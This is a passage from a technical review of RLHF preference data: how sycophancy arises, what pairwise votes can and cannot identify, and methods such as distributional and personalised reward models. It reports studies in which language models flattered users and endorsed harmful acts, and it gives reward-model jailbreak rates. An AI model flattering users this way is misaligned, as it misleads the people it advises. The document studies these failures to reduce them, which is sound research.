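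The team used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by people the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. One user asked about leaving trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-rated human answer was that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up.

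In three experiments, 2,405 participants read responses from or talked with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. They rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that model again. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had used the non-sycophantic model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. According to the paper, as quoted by Associated Press (2026), the feature that causes harm also drives engagement.

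These participants judged advice about conflicts, often their own, whereas contractors usually judge responses to someone else. Their ratings are more relevant to user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, than to paid comparisons. Quality ratings also can't be converted into a vote share, so the study doesn't provide a figure for the reward-gap calculation. It doesn't compare models before and after preference training either, so it can't show that RLHF made them sycophantic. The Reddit users who supplied the human baseline may be harsher than most people, and all the participants were English speakers in the United States.

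### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions can also bias their preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who spend long periods under stress or reading distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance that they pick the comforting response by 15 percentage points. That response's overall share of the vote then rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1, the policy produces the comforting response 77% of the time.

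Collecting more votes would not reduce a bias that raters share, because their errors all point the same way. If raters who share an employer and a schedule also tend to shift together, their votes contain less information than the same number of independent votes. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the votes are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the bias harder to estimate but doesn't change its average size.

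These calculations all use invented numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that content moderators and people who label unsafe material have worked under sustained psychological strain, often for the kinds of contractor that also supply preference raters. They present no direct evidence that strain changes how raters compare responses, and they describe the link between this strain and reward models as a hypothesis.

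They also set out predictions that could prove their hypothesis wrong. Raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen, which only companies with records on individual raters can check. In models, the comforting style should appear mostly in responses to people in distress, whereas a general push towards warmth would also affect factual answers. Their proposed pilot would measure this style in three successive versions of Tulu 3, a model with public weights, using 200 prompts. But a language model, not human raters, judged the new comparisons in Tulu's preference training, so the pilot could show only that the measurements work. To test the cause, researchers would have to compare raters' choices under stressful and neutral conditions, which raises ethical problems.

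### Other explanations for sycophancy

The bias towards agreement may come from the reward model rather than the votes. A reward model has to generalise from limited data, and it could learn that confident, encouraging responses win, even if raters chose them because they were usually right. It would then reward an encouraging response that endorses a mistake. Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response. They also scored responses with reward models and did not ask people to vote on the same pairs, so their measurements can't rule it out. If people split evenly on pairs where the reward model favours agreement, the bias comes from the reward model.

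The optimiser is a less likely source of the bias towards agreement. Under a fixed reward, training can only favour what the reward favours, although strong training may be driven by a few extreme scores rather than the average. Real training is approximate and could add its own errors, but there is no obvious reason for those errors to favour agreement.

Some sycophancy may be deliberate. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had used RLHF to make models sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

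If the votes do favor agreement, some raters may share the user's mistake and believe they are choosing the accurate response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If so, having someone else judge them would reduce the bias, but no one has tested this. Other raters may mistake validation for good judgment. Participants in the *Science* study often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many made this mistake. Both kinds of rater would choose differently if they were better informed, but the Bradley–Terry model represents their mistaken choices as preferences.

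Raters may also simply value agreement. After a quarrel, a person can want support and prefer a response they know is one-sided. Such choices might fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, in which case the fitted reward measures what these raters want. Neither more careful raters nor a better fit would then make the resulting policy less sycophantic. The fault would lie with the developers, who chose immediate preference as the target when they wanted something else, such as advice that the user would still endorse a month later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking future releases over problems with a model's behavior even when tests with users look good, which amounts to changing the target in this way.

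## What comparisons alone cannot reveal, and which extra data help

More comparisons won't show whether raters favor an agreeable response by mistake or because they want support. Statisticians say that a kind of data *identifies* a quantity if an unlimited amount of it would determine that quantity uniquely. Comparisons identify very little about why raters choose as they do, so developers who want to know why must also collect other data.

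### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two answers and each answer gets 500 votes. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the answers equal scores. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that very different populations can produce this split, and that each calls for a different response.

| What the raters are like | What the developer should do |
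|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and might choose differently on a second reading | Treat the disagreement as noise and average it out |
| Half firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other | Give different users different answers |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form required a choice | Ask for more information, or abstain |

In their model, a rater's real answer can be "first", "second" or "no preference". For each rater, let m be the chance that the real answer is "first" minus the chance that it is "second". Three quantities describe the population. The average direction μ is the mean of m, the lasting disagreement τ is the variance of m between raters, and α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

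If raters without a preference pick at random, the first answer gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes. Anonymous forced choices therefore identify μ. They leave τ and α free to take any values of zero or more that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For an even split, μ is 0, and all three populations in the table are allowed, with (τ, α) equal to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A lopsided vote is ambiguous too. If the first answer gets 70% of the votes, 70% of raters may firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other, or 40% may firmly prefer it while the remaining 60% don't care and split evenly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably beat a coin toss at telling two such populations apart.

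It is optimistic to assume that raters with no preference pick at random. If they tend to click the first answer, the votes don't even identify which answer is preferred.

### What a fit to the votes recovers

With unlimited data, developers would know the exact share of votes each response gets in every pair that raters compared. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) treat these shares as the preference information in comparisons. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

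If no set of scores matches the vote shares exactly, more comparisons make the best-fitting scores more precise but don't remove their error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated votes that the Bradley–Terry model could represent and votes that it couldn't, using 131,072 comparisons. The predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second, even though the scores were converging on the same target.

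A perfect fit doesn't vindicate the rater model either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly whenever, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate distributions. The score of a response is then

log(its probability among winners / its probability among losers).

Suppose a developer pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and always marks the strong model's answer as the winner. If an answer makes up 30% of the strong model's output and 10% of the weak model's, its score is log 3, or about 1.10. The Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly even though no rater has compared any answers, and the score measures how typical the answer is of the strong model. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may fit badly when developers create the winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are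 then not independent.

The choice of pairs also matters. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which is high when the compared pairs allow precise estimates of the score differences that matter in later use. They trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each on general instruction-following. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Two datasets that emphasise safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A dataset with higher connectivity to the test gave 78%, although its reward gaps were smaller, and training data from the same source as the test gave 82%. Choosing better pairs takes planning but no extra votes, though it doesn't help explain an even split.

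### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters who judge an evenly split pair of responses disagree 50% of the time. If each rater judges the pair again weeks later and contradicts their first choice only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between raters.

To calculate how much, write each choice as +1 or −1. Two choices disagree with probability (1 − their average product)/2. For two different raters the average product is μ², and for one rater judging twice it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting gives

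disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2.

In the example, τ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The maximum is 1, for two equal camps that never waver.

This still fits more than one population. There might be two equal camps whose members pick their favorite about 95% of the time. Or 80% of raters might belong to two camps whose members always pick their favorite, while the other 20% have no preference and pick at random. In both cases, raters contradict themselves about 10% of the time.

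Letting raters answer "no preference" would separate these, because nobody in the first population would choose it and 20% of the second would. That option alone can't distinguish raters with firm opposing views from raters who are unsure, since neither group abstains. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together identify all three quantities, but neither is enough alone.

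Repeats require a second judgment from the same rater, so the developer must keep track of who made the first. They also work only if raters judge afresh. Suppose every rater is unsure, but 80% of second answers are repeated from memory. Raters then contradict themselves 10% of the time, and the formula gives τ = 0.8 when the true value is 0. A habit of picking the answer on the left also looks like a firm opinion unless the second showing swaps the order. And as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge, raters can differ consistently because they read the instructions differently, not because they hold different values.

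A "no preference" button leaves fewer votes to learn from, since an abstention doesn't show which answer the rater prefers, and tired raters might use it to skip the pairs that need the most care. It also doesn't distinguish between two equally good answers and two answers that the rater can't compare. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a separate option for each case.

Measuring disagreement on a single pair takes many judgments. Saravanan and colleagues give cautious bounds on how many are guaranteed to be enough to pick the right row of the table. For a pair whose τ and α each lie 0.1 from the developer's cut-offs, the bounds at 95% confidence are about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated judgments and 1,000 votes with a "no preference" option. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds per pair were enough to choose reliably.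 But all the tests used synthetic data generated from the theorems' own assumptions, and RLHF datasets often have only one vote per pair.

The formula for τ holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over a dataset. A developer could therefore use a modest sample of repeated comparisons to estimate how much of the raters' disagreement is lasting, but not to identify the pairs where it occurs.

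### Marking answers as acceptable

Neither a comparison nor a "no preference" answer shows whether both responses are good or both are bad. Raters can provide that information by judging each response separately. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater might accept both 1957 and 1963 as answers, but a comparison forces one of them to lose.

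Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers from different language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79.4%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The team call the additional acceptable answers "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the top answer discards them.

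This figure is less striking than it looks because participants marked 65% of answers (625 of 963) as acceptable. If each mark independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers that a majority accepted. The result therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. When all three participants had to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one acceptable answer, compared with about 18% if the marks were independent.

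The study also didn't train a reward model. A reward model can score two acceptable answers almost equally, and whether the policy keeps both then depends on the KL weight. Marking each answer separately adds a common zero point for different prompts, which comparisons lack, but it requires people to judge every answer. People also put that zero in different places. The strictest participant accepted 1.33 of the three answers on average, and the most lenient accepted 2.69.

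### Value, attention and habit look the same in the votes

Repeats and abstentions help to explain disagreement, but they don't show whether raters noticed what matters. In Xing's rater model, the log odds of a choice are η + β · Δ, where η is a default, β is choice precision and Δ is the true difference in value. The votes identify only the total. A 60% vote has log odds of 0.405, and all of these explain it:

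| True difference Δ | Choice precision β | Default η | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | The winner is slightly better |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | The winner is much better, but few raters notice |
| −1 | 1 | 1.405 | The winner is worse, and a habit favors it |

Xing proves that any assignment of true values to the responses, even one that reverses every majority, can reproduce a dataset of votes. One can pick any precisions β and set each default η to the remainder, η = log odds − β · Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two responses' true values. Without defaults, the majority is right on every pair with an uneven vote, but the size of each gap is still unknown if β can vary from pair to pair. A larger network doesn't help, and adding a statistical prior only selects one explanation, which the votes provide no way to correct.

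Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative about the gap between two responses when the split is near 50/50, so a developer deciding which pairs need more votes might choose the near-even ones. But if the split is even because β is low, each extra vote reveals little, and the developer is paying for judgments on flaws that raters can't see.

### What response times add

The time a rater takes to choose provides information that the choice itself does not. Xing tested this with data from the perception experiment with rotated bars, where the true difference ranged from 0 to 3 steps. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference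 was largest.

That is a weak clue, since knowing exactly which of four sizes was present could provide up to 2 bits, but it becomes useful over many choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average utility gap among anonymous raters, which choices alone can't identify.

In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a rater gathers noisy evidence about two answers until the total reaches k, and they choose the first answer, or −k, and they choose the second. The evidence drifts at a rate v, equal to that rater's utility gap between the answers. The chance of choosing the first answer is then σ(2kv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2k. Under this model, raters with strong preferences also tend to reach a threshold sooner.

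The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the weighted choices, counting them as positive for one answer and negative for the other. With k = 1, the weights in the model's units of time are:

| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected weighted choice of any rater equals that rater's utility gap. The average weighted choice over many raters therefore approaches their average utility gap, even if each rater chooses only once. The method estimates k from the same response times, relying mainly on the fastest ones. In the Pell Grant example, the few students who need the grant would choose quickly and the rest more slowly, so the minority could outweigh the majority. If the model's assumptions hold, a policy chosen this way loses no average utility with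 unlimited data.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters and on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They wanted to recover the average weight that people gave to money and to delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from response times was about 3.6 degrees from the target direction, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the choices alone was about 6.5 degrees from it. Both estimates are close to the target, and the task has only two features. They did not test the method on ratings of language models.

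Response times are easy to collect. Xing says that labelling platforms typically record them already, although standard preference datasets don't include them. The assumptions needed to use them are a bigger problem. Echenique and colleagues treat k as the same for everyone, so their method treats a cautious rater who takes longer to decide as caring less. A rater who glances at the page and picks the longer answer could receive the largest weight. The method also needs to adjust for reading time, because long answers take longer to read whatever the rater thinks of them. Raters who learned that speed counts could gain influence by answering quickly.

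Response times may not expose hidden flaws either. Xing suggests they could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters failed to resolve. But in the perception experiment, choices were slower when differences were small. A rater who doesn't notice a wrong dosage gathers no evidence about it, and may take just as long as they would over two equally good answers.

### Linking votes to raters

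Developers can also record which votes came from the same person, without recording who the person is. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use such links to correct DPO for differences between raters. When utility gaps vary, the pooled vote is approximately

σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · (variance of the gaps).

The second derivative σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. It is negative for positive gaps, so variation between raters pulls the vote towards 50%. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0. The pooled vote is 69%, from which an ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.80. With the correct variance of 1, the formula gives 1.03, much closer to the true average of 1.

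By the same reasoning as for τ, we can identify the variance if we know which votes came from the same rater, but not if the votes are anonymous. The rater doesn't have to see the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a network on linked votes about different pairs to predict how often one person would make both choices. Their correction is approximate and becomes less reliable as raters differ more.

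Finding the average reward gap between two answers exactly takes far more data. Suppose there are two types of rater, with gaps of 2 and −1, and one of each type votes on every pair. Both choose the first answer 23.7% of the time and both choose the second 8.7% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these rates is 1, which is the sum of the two gaps, and half of that is the average. This calculation uses only the 32% of cases in which the two raters agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy with enough data must discard every disagreement.

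In a test with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the team generated new votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which isn't possible with real raters. Alternatively, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. That uses all the votes, but the developer has to know each rater's type and store several models, and it still assumes that different people's scores are on the same scale.

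Rankings are another way to learn how raters' preferences vary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need "ternary" preferences, over three responses instead of two. Two populations can both split evenly on every pair of responses but have different first choices. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish these populations, but a ranking of all three responses from each rater can. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four or more responses at a time, so its developers had this information, but they split each ranking into separate pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss.

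Ranking three responses takes more reading than comparing two, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses are. If raters never contradict themselves, even unlimited rankings leave average utility unknown.

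## Distributional preference learning

A Bradley–Terry reward model can give the same score to a response that every rater finds acceptable and to one that half of them love and half hate. Distributional preference learning (DPL) is meant to distinguish them by training the reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as the Borda theorem. They wanted to help developers find responses where hidden context matters and optionally steer a policy away from them.

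### The two versions and their losses

As before, u(a, z) is the utility of response a when the hidden context is z. DPL estimates how u(a, z) varies with z. The reward model is still a language model with a new last layer, trained only on pairwise choices, but it outputs more than one number for each response.

The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and treats the utility of a as a draw from a bell curve with those values. (A function called softplus, log(1 + eˣ), keeps σ positive.) To predict a choice, it compares one draw for a with an independent draw for b. The difference between the draws has mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)², so

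P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of this probability, with the chosen response as a. If σ were the same for every response, this would be Thurstone's model.

The model learns about σ from patterns across several pairs. Take three responses:

| Response | μ | σ |
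|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | −1 | 0.5 |

The formula gives 63% for a over b, 92% for b over c and 74% for a over c. If all three had the same σ, the first two votes would imply 96% for a over c. A large σ for a explains the lower figure, because it pulls the votes on a towards an even split. Raters may disagree about a, but raters who agree about it and find it hard to judge could produce the same votes, so a large σ doesn't always mean that people want different things.

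The categorical version does not assume a bell curve. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced levels and outputs a probability for each. The predicted vote is

P(a over b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(b) · wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if level i is higher than level j, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are the same. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. Suppose a is at the top level for 60% of contexts and the bottom level for 40%, while b is at a middle level half the time and the top level half the time. Then P(a over b) is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × ½ = 45%.

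This version can represent a response that people either love or hate, whereas a bell curve would put most of the probability in the middle, where no rater's opinion lies. However, the loss uses only the order of the levels, so moving the middle levels closer to 0 would change the average utility of many responses without changing any predicted vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues also reward the network slightly for spreading its probabilities over the levels, which makes training more stable but tends to make the distributions wider than needed to fit the votes.

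### Measuring how much the text explains

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with a version of r², a standard measure from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

The value of r² lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the text of a response completely determines its utility, and 1 − r² is the share of the variation in utility that comes from hidden context.

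They first tested DPL on the artificial data they had used to check the Borda theorem, where hidden context affected only the options numbered 0.8 or more. DPL correctly gave wide distributions only to those options. The options' true mean utilities have a variance of 0.083, and the average variance within an option is 0.163, so r² is 0.34. Hidden context accounts for two-thirds of the total variance, and all of that comes from a fifth of the options.

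The r² measure is harder to interpret on real data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Neither change affects r². But if raters compare only responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the votes unchanged, and this does affect r². Suppose two prompts each have two responses, with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 within each response. Then r² is 0.5. Adding 4 to both means for the second prompt raises r² to 0.83, although every predicted vote stays the same. An r² pooled over many prompts therefore depends partly on constants that the votes don't determine, so the difference in r² between two similar datasets is more informative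 than either value alone.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models on their relabelled version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which the prompt doesn't reveal the rater's standard. The reward models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
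| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest when the data mix the two standards, as it should be. But a value of 0.53 indicates mixed standards in one column and a single standard in the other, so a developer with only one dataset and one value could not conclude much from it.

The team also tested whether DPL could help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response from a model that would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The test used 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with raters about which response to an ordinary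 prompt is more helpful.

Risk-averse DPL scores each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value its utility falls below in only 1% of contexts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful response has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, which is large because raters who judge helpfulness like the response and raters who judge harm don't. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusal scores higher despite its lower mean, because its 0.01 quantile is −0.2, compared with −2.7 for the harmful response.

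| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

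The gain comes from risk aversion. Without it, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. One possible reason is that DPL can fit a harmful response's lost votes with a large σ and leave its mean high, while a standard model can fit them only by lowering the response's score.

The standard model scored the harmful response higher in 47 pairs, compared with 38 for risk-averse mean-and-variance DPL and 25 for risk-averse categorical DPL. The nine-pair difference between the standard model and mean-and-variance DPL is too small to rely on. The drop from 47 to 25 with categorical DPL is more convincing, but helpfulness accuracy also fell by 2 percentage points.

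The team tested only how reward models score existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the new scores. Training a chatbot on them would push it toward responses with a high 0.01 quantile, including any whose σ the reward model had underestimated. If developers have recorded which question each rater was answering, they can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. DPL is more useful when nobody recorded the context, for example because raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

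Risk aversion also suits jailbreaks better than other kinds of disagreement. When the alternative has a fixed utility, a contested response ranks above it only if fewer than 1% of raters would prefer the alternative. This gives almost any minority a veto, which is reasonable when the minority objects to harm. But a veto doesn't help a minority that needs something most people dislike, such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant case.

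### Later evidence

There seems to be no published replication of the jailbreak result. An and Du's 2026 survey mentions it but cites the original experiment. In the nearest later test, Fang and colleagues trained mean-and-variance models on four datasets that record how the votes on each pair divided. The plain version of the model did about as well as Bradley–Terry. For example, a 3-billion-parameter network trained this way on MultiPref picked the better response in 73.2% of pairs on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry trained on the same vote shares and 75.9% for Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels. When they used the plain version to train a policy with PPO, the policy's responses soon got worse, as judged by a larger reward model.

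Fang and colleagues propose adding two labels to individual responses, one for whether the response is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response is above the low one 84% of the time and above the high one 50% of the time. A bell curve that fits those percentages must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The labels therefore determine both the mean and the standard deviation, which comparisons alone can't do.

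With these labels, benchmark accuracy in the MultiPref example rose to between 78% and 82%, and PPO training remained stable. Fang and colleagues also sampled several responses to a prompt and kept the best, and they got better results choosing by a low quantile than by the mean. This is some independent support for risk aversion, although the test measured general quality, not resistance to jailbreaks.

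It is less clear that modelling disagreement produced the improvement. The labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, each of which gave a response one overall score, so the labels contained no information about how raters differ. They did contain a stronger model's opinion of each response, which the Bradley–Terry models in the comparison lacked.

### When one context affects both responses

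DPL compares utilities drawn independently for the two responses, but in reality a single context determines both. A rater who is easy to please, for instance, may like both responses.

Suppose half the raters value response a at 10 and response b at 9, and the other half value them at 1 and 0. Everyone chooses a. But if we draw the two utilities independently from their true distributions, b wins whenever a is worth 1 and b is worth 9, which happens a quarter of the time. The true distributions therefore predict that a gets 75% of the votes, when it actually gets 100%. Minimizing the loss favors distributions that don't overlap, such as two single points, and the real spread can't be recovered from the votes.

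This does no harm if a and b are the only options, since everybody prefers a. It matters more when we add a response c that every rater values at 5.

| Response | Utility to half the raters | Utility to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 |
| b | 9 | 0 |
| c | 5 | 5 |

Now a always beats b, and each of them beats c in half the votes. With independent draws, a can always beat b only if a's whole distribution lies above b's. To split the votes evenly with both, c's draw must be above a's half the time and below b's the other half. DPL can match these votes only by giving c a wide distribution, even though c is the one response on which all raters agree. A risk-averse score would then rank c last, although c is the safest of the three, with a true 0.01 quantile of 5, compared with 1 for a and 0 for b.

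With a fourth response that everyone values at 6, no set of independent distributions can match all the votes. Training then produces a compromise that depends on which kinds of response are most common. The artificial test was favorable to DPL because four-fifths of the options had a fixed utility, which made the contested ones stand out. DPL is less trustworthy when a context such as a taste for long answers affects a large share of the responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions DPL estimates the distribution accurately.

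### Too little data is a different problem

DPL does not measure the uncertainty that comes from training a reward model on few comparisons of a certain kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that DPL's distributions stay wide even with unlimited data if hidden context affects the votes. For an unfamiliar kind of response, the network still outputs some σ, but that σ is itself only an estimate and may be far too small.

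The usual tool for scarce data is an ensemble of reward models, which disagree mainly where comparisons are few.

| Situation | Spread within one DPL model | Disagreement between ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparisons, raters agree | Small | Small |
| Many comparisons, raters divided | Large, if DPL works | Small |
| Few comparisons | Unreliable | Usually large |

Developers could measure both the effect of hidden context and the uncertainty from limited data by training an ensemble of DPL models. If three models give a response means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 4, the average variance of 4 is an estimate of the effect of hidden context, and the variance of the means, about 0.67, reflects the shortage of data. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the variance of the means but not the average variance, which developers can reduce only by finding out what the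 hidden context is.

### Reward models that represent the context

Several methods go further than DPL by giving the reward model an input that represents the context. The same context then applies to every response, which avoids the problem of independent draws. However, each method needs data that anonymous single votes don't provide.

| Method | What stands for the context | Extra data needed |
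|---|---|---|
| Context-aware preference models | A written description | Descriptions of the user or situation |
| Variational preference learning | A hidden variable inferred from example choices | Several choices that share a rater or standard |
| Low-rank personalised rewards | A few weights for each rater | Links between each rater's votes |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensembles | Several complete reward models | Several votes on each pair |

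In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split preference modeling into two steps, working out the context and then judging the responses in that context. If the context is uncertain, they average a response's scores across the possible contexts, weighted by each context's probability. They prove that the error in the reward gap between two responses is at most the sum of the error from misjudging the responses within a context and the error from misjudging which context applies.

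The second part can be large. Suppose a technical answer is better by 2 for doctors and worse by 3 for patients, and 70% of the people who send a certain prompt are doctors. The average gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 in favor of the technical answer. A model with the correct gap for each group but an estimate that only half the users are doctors computes an average of −0.5 and ranks the wrong answer higher.

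Pitis and colleagues object that DPL leaves the context implicit. If a preference reverses between two contexts, two wide distributions don't show which response suits the person asking. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 such reversals and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on them. In their tests, this model was better at judging responses in context than GPT-4 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They also found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful written profile. The contexts were synthetic and deliberately clear, so real ones, which users often leave unstated, are likely to be harder.

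**Variational preference learning** treats the context as a hidden variable that a network infers from a few choices. The exact distribution of that variable is usually too hard to calculate, so the network learns to output a simpler approximation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a related reward model that reads example choices sharing a standard, such as a preference for brevity, and outputs a distribution over the probability that one response beats another by that standard.

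The distribution is a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. With both parameters at 1, the curve is flat, so every probability is equally likely. With both at 50, it is concentrated within about 5 percentage points of one half. Both curves average 50%, so a single score gap of 0 can't distinguish them. But the flat curve represents uncertainty about which response the standard favors, while the concentrated curve represents confidence that the vote would be close.

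**Low-rank personalised rewards.** Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds on LoRe, a 2025 method that describes many people's preferences with a few shared reward functions. Each rater n has a short list of weights, and that rater's reward for response a is

rₙ(a) = wₙ₁ · v₁(a) + wₙ₂ · v₂(a) + … + wₙₖ · vₖ(a).

One network outputs the shared functions v₁ to vₖ. Training fits the network and all the raters' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on votes labeled by rater. Adding a new person then requires estimating only that person's k weights. Freedman cites a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough. LoRe requires the weights to be zero or positive, which makes it hard to represent someone who dislikes what others like, so Freedman allows negative weights.

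Freedman tested the approach on simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as equality and respect for authority. The fitted rewards put pairs of responses in the same order as the raters' true rewards 86% to 91% of the time. Freedman supplied the six concerns by hand, so this result shows that a few weights can be estimated well when the shared functions are right, but learning those functions from real votes is harder.

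Having a separate reward for each person also lets developers choose a voting rule explicitly instead of applying the Borda count by default. In Freedman's simulation, groups of 30 raters voted on responses to three questions under four rules, including Borda. When the raters all came from one century, the four rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the raters came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. The test was very small, but its results fit the expectation that the choice of voting rule matters more when raters are more varied.

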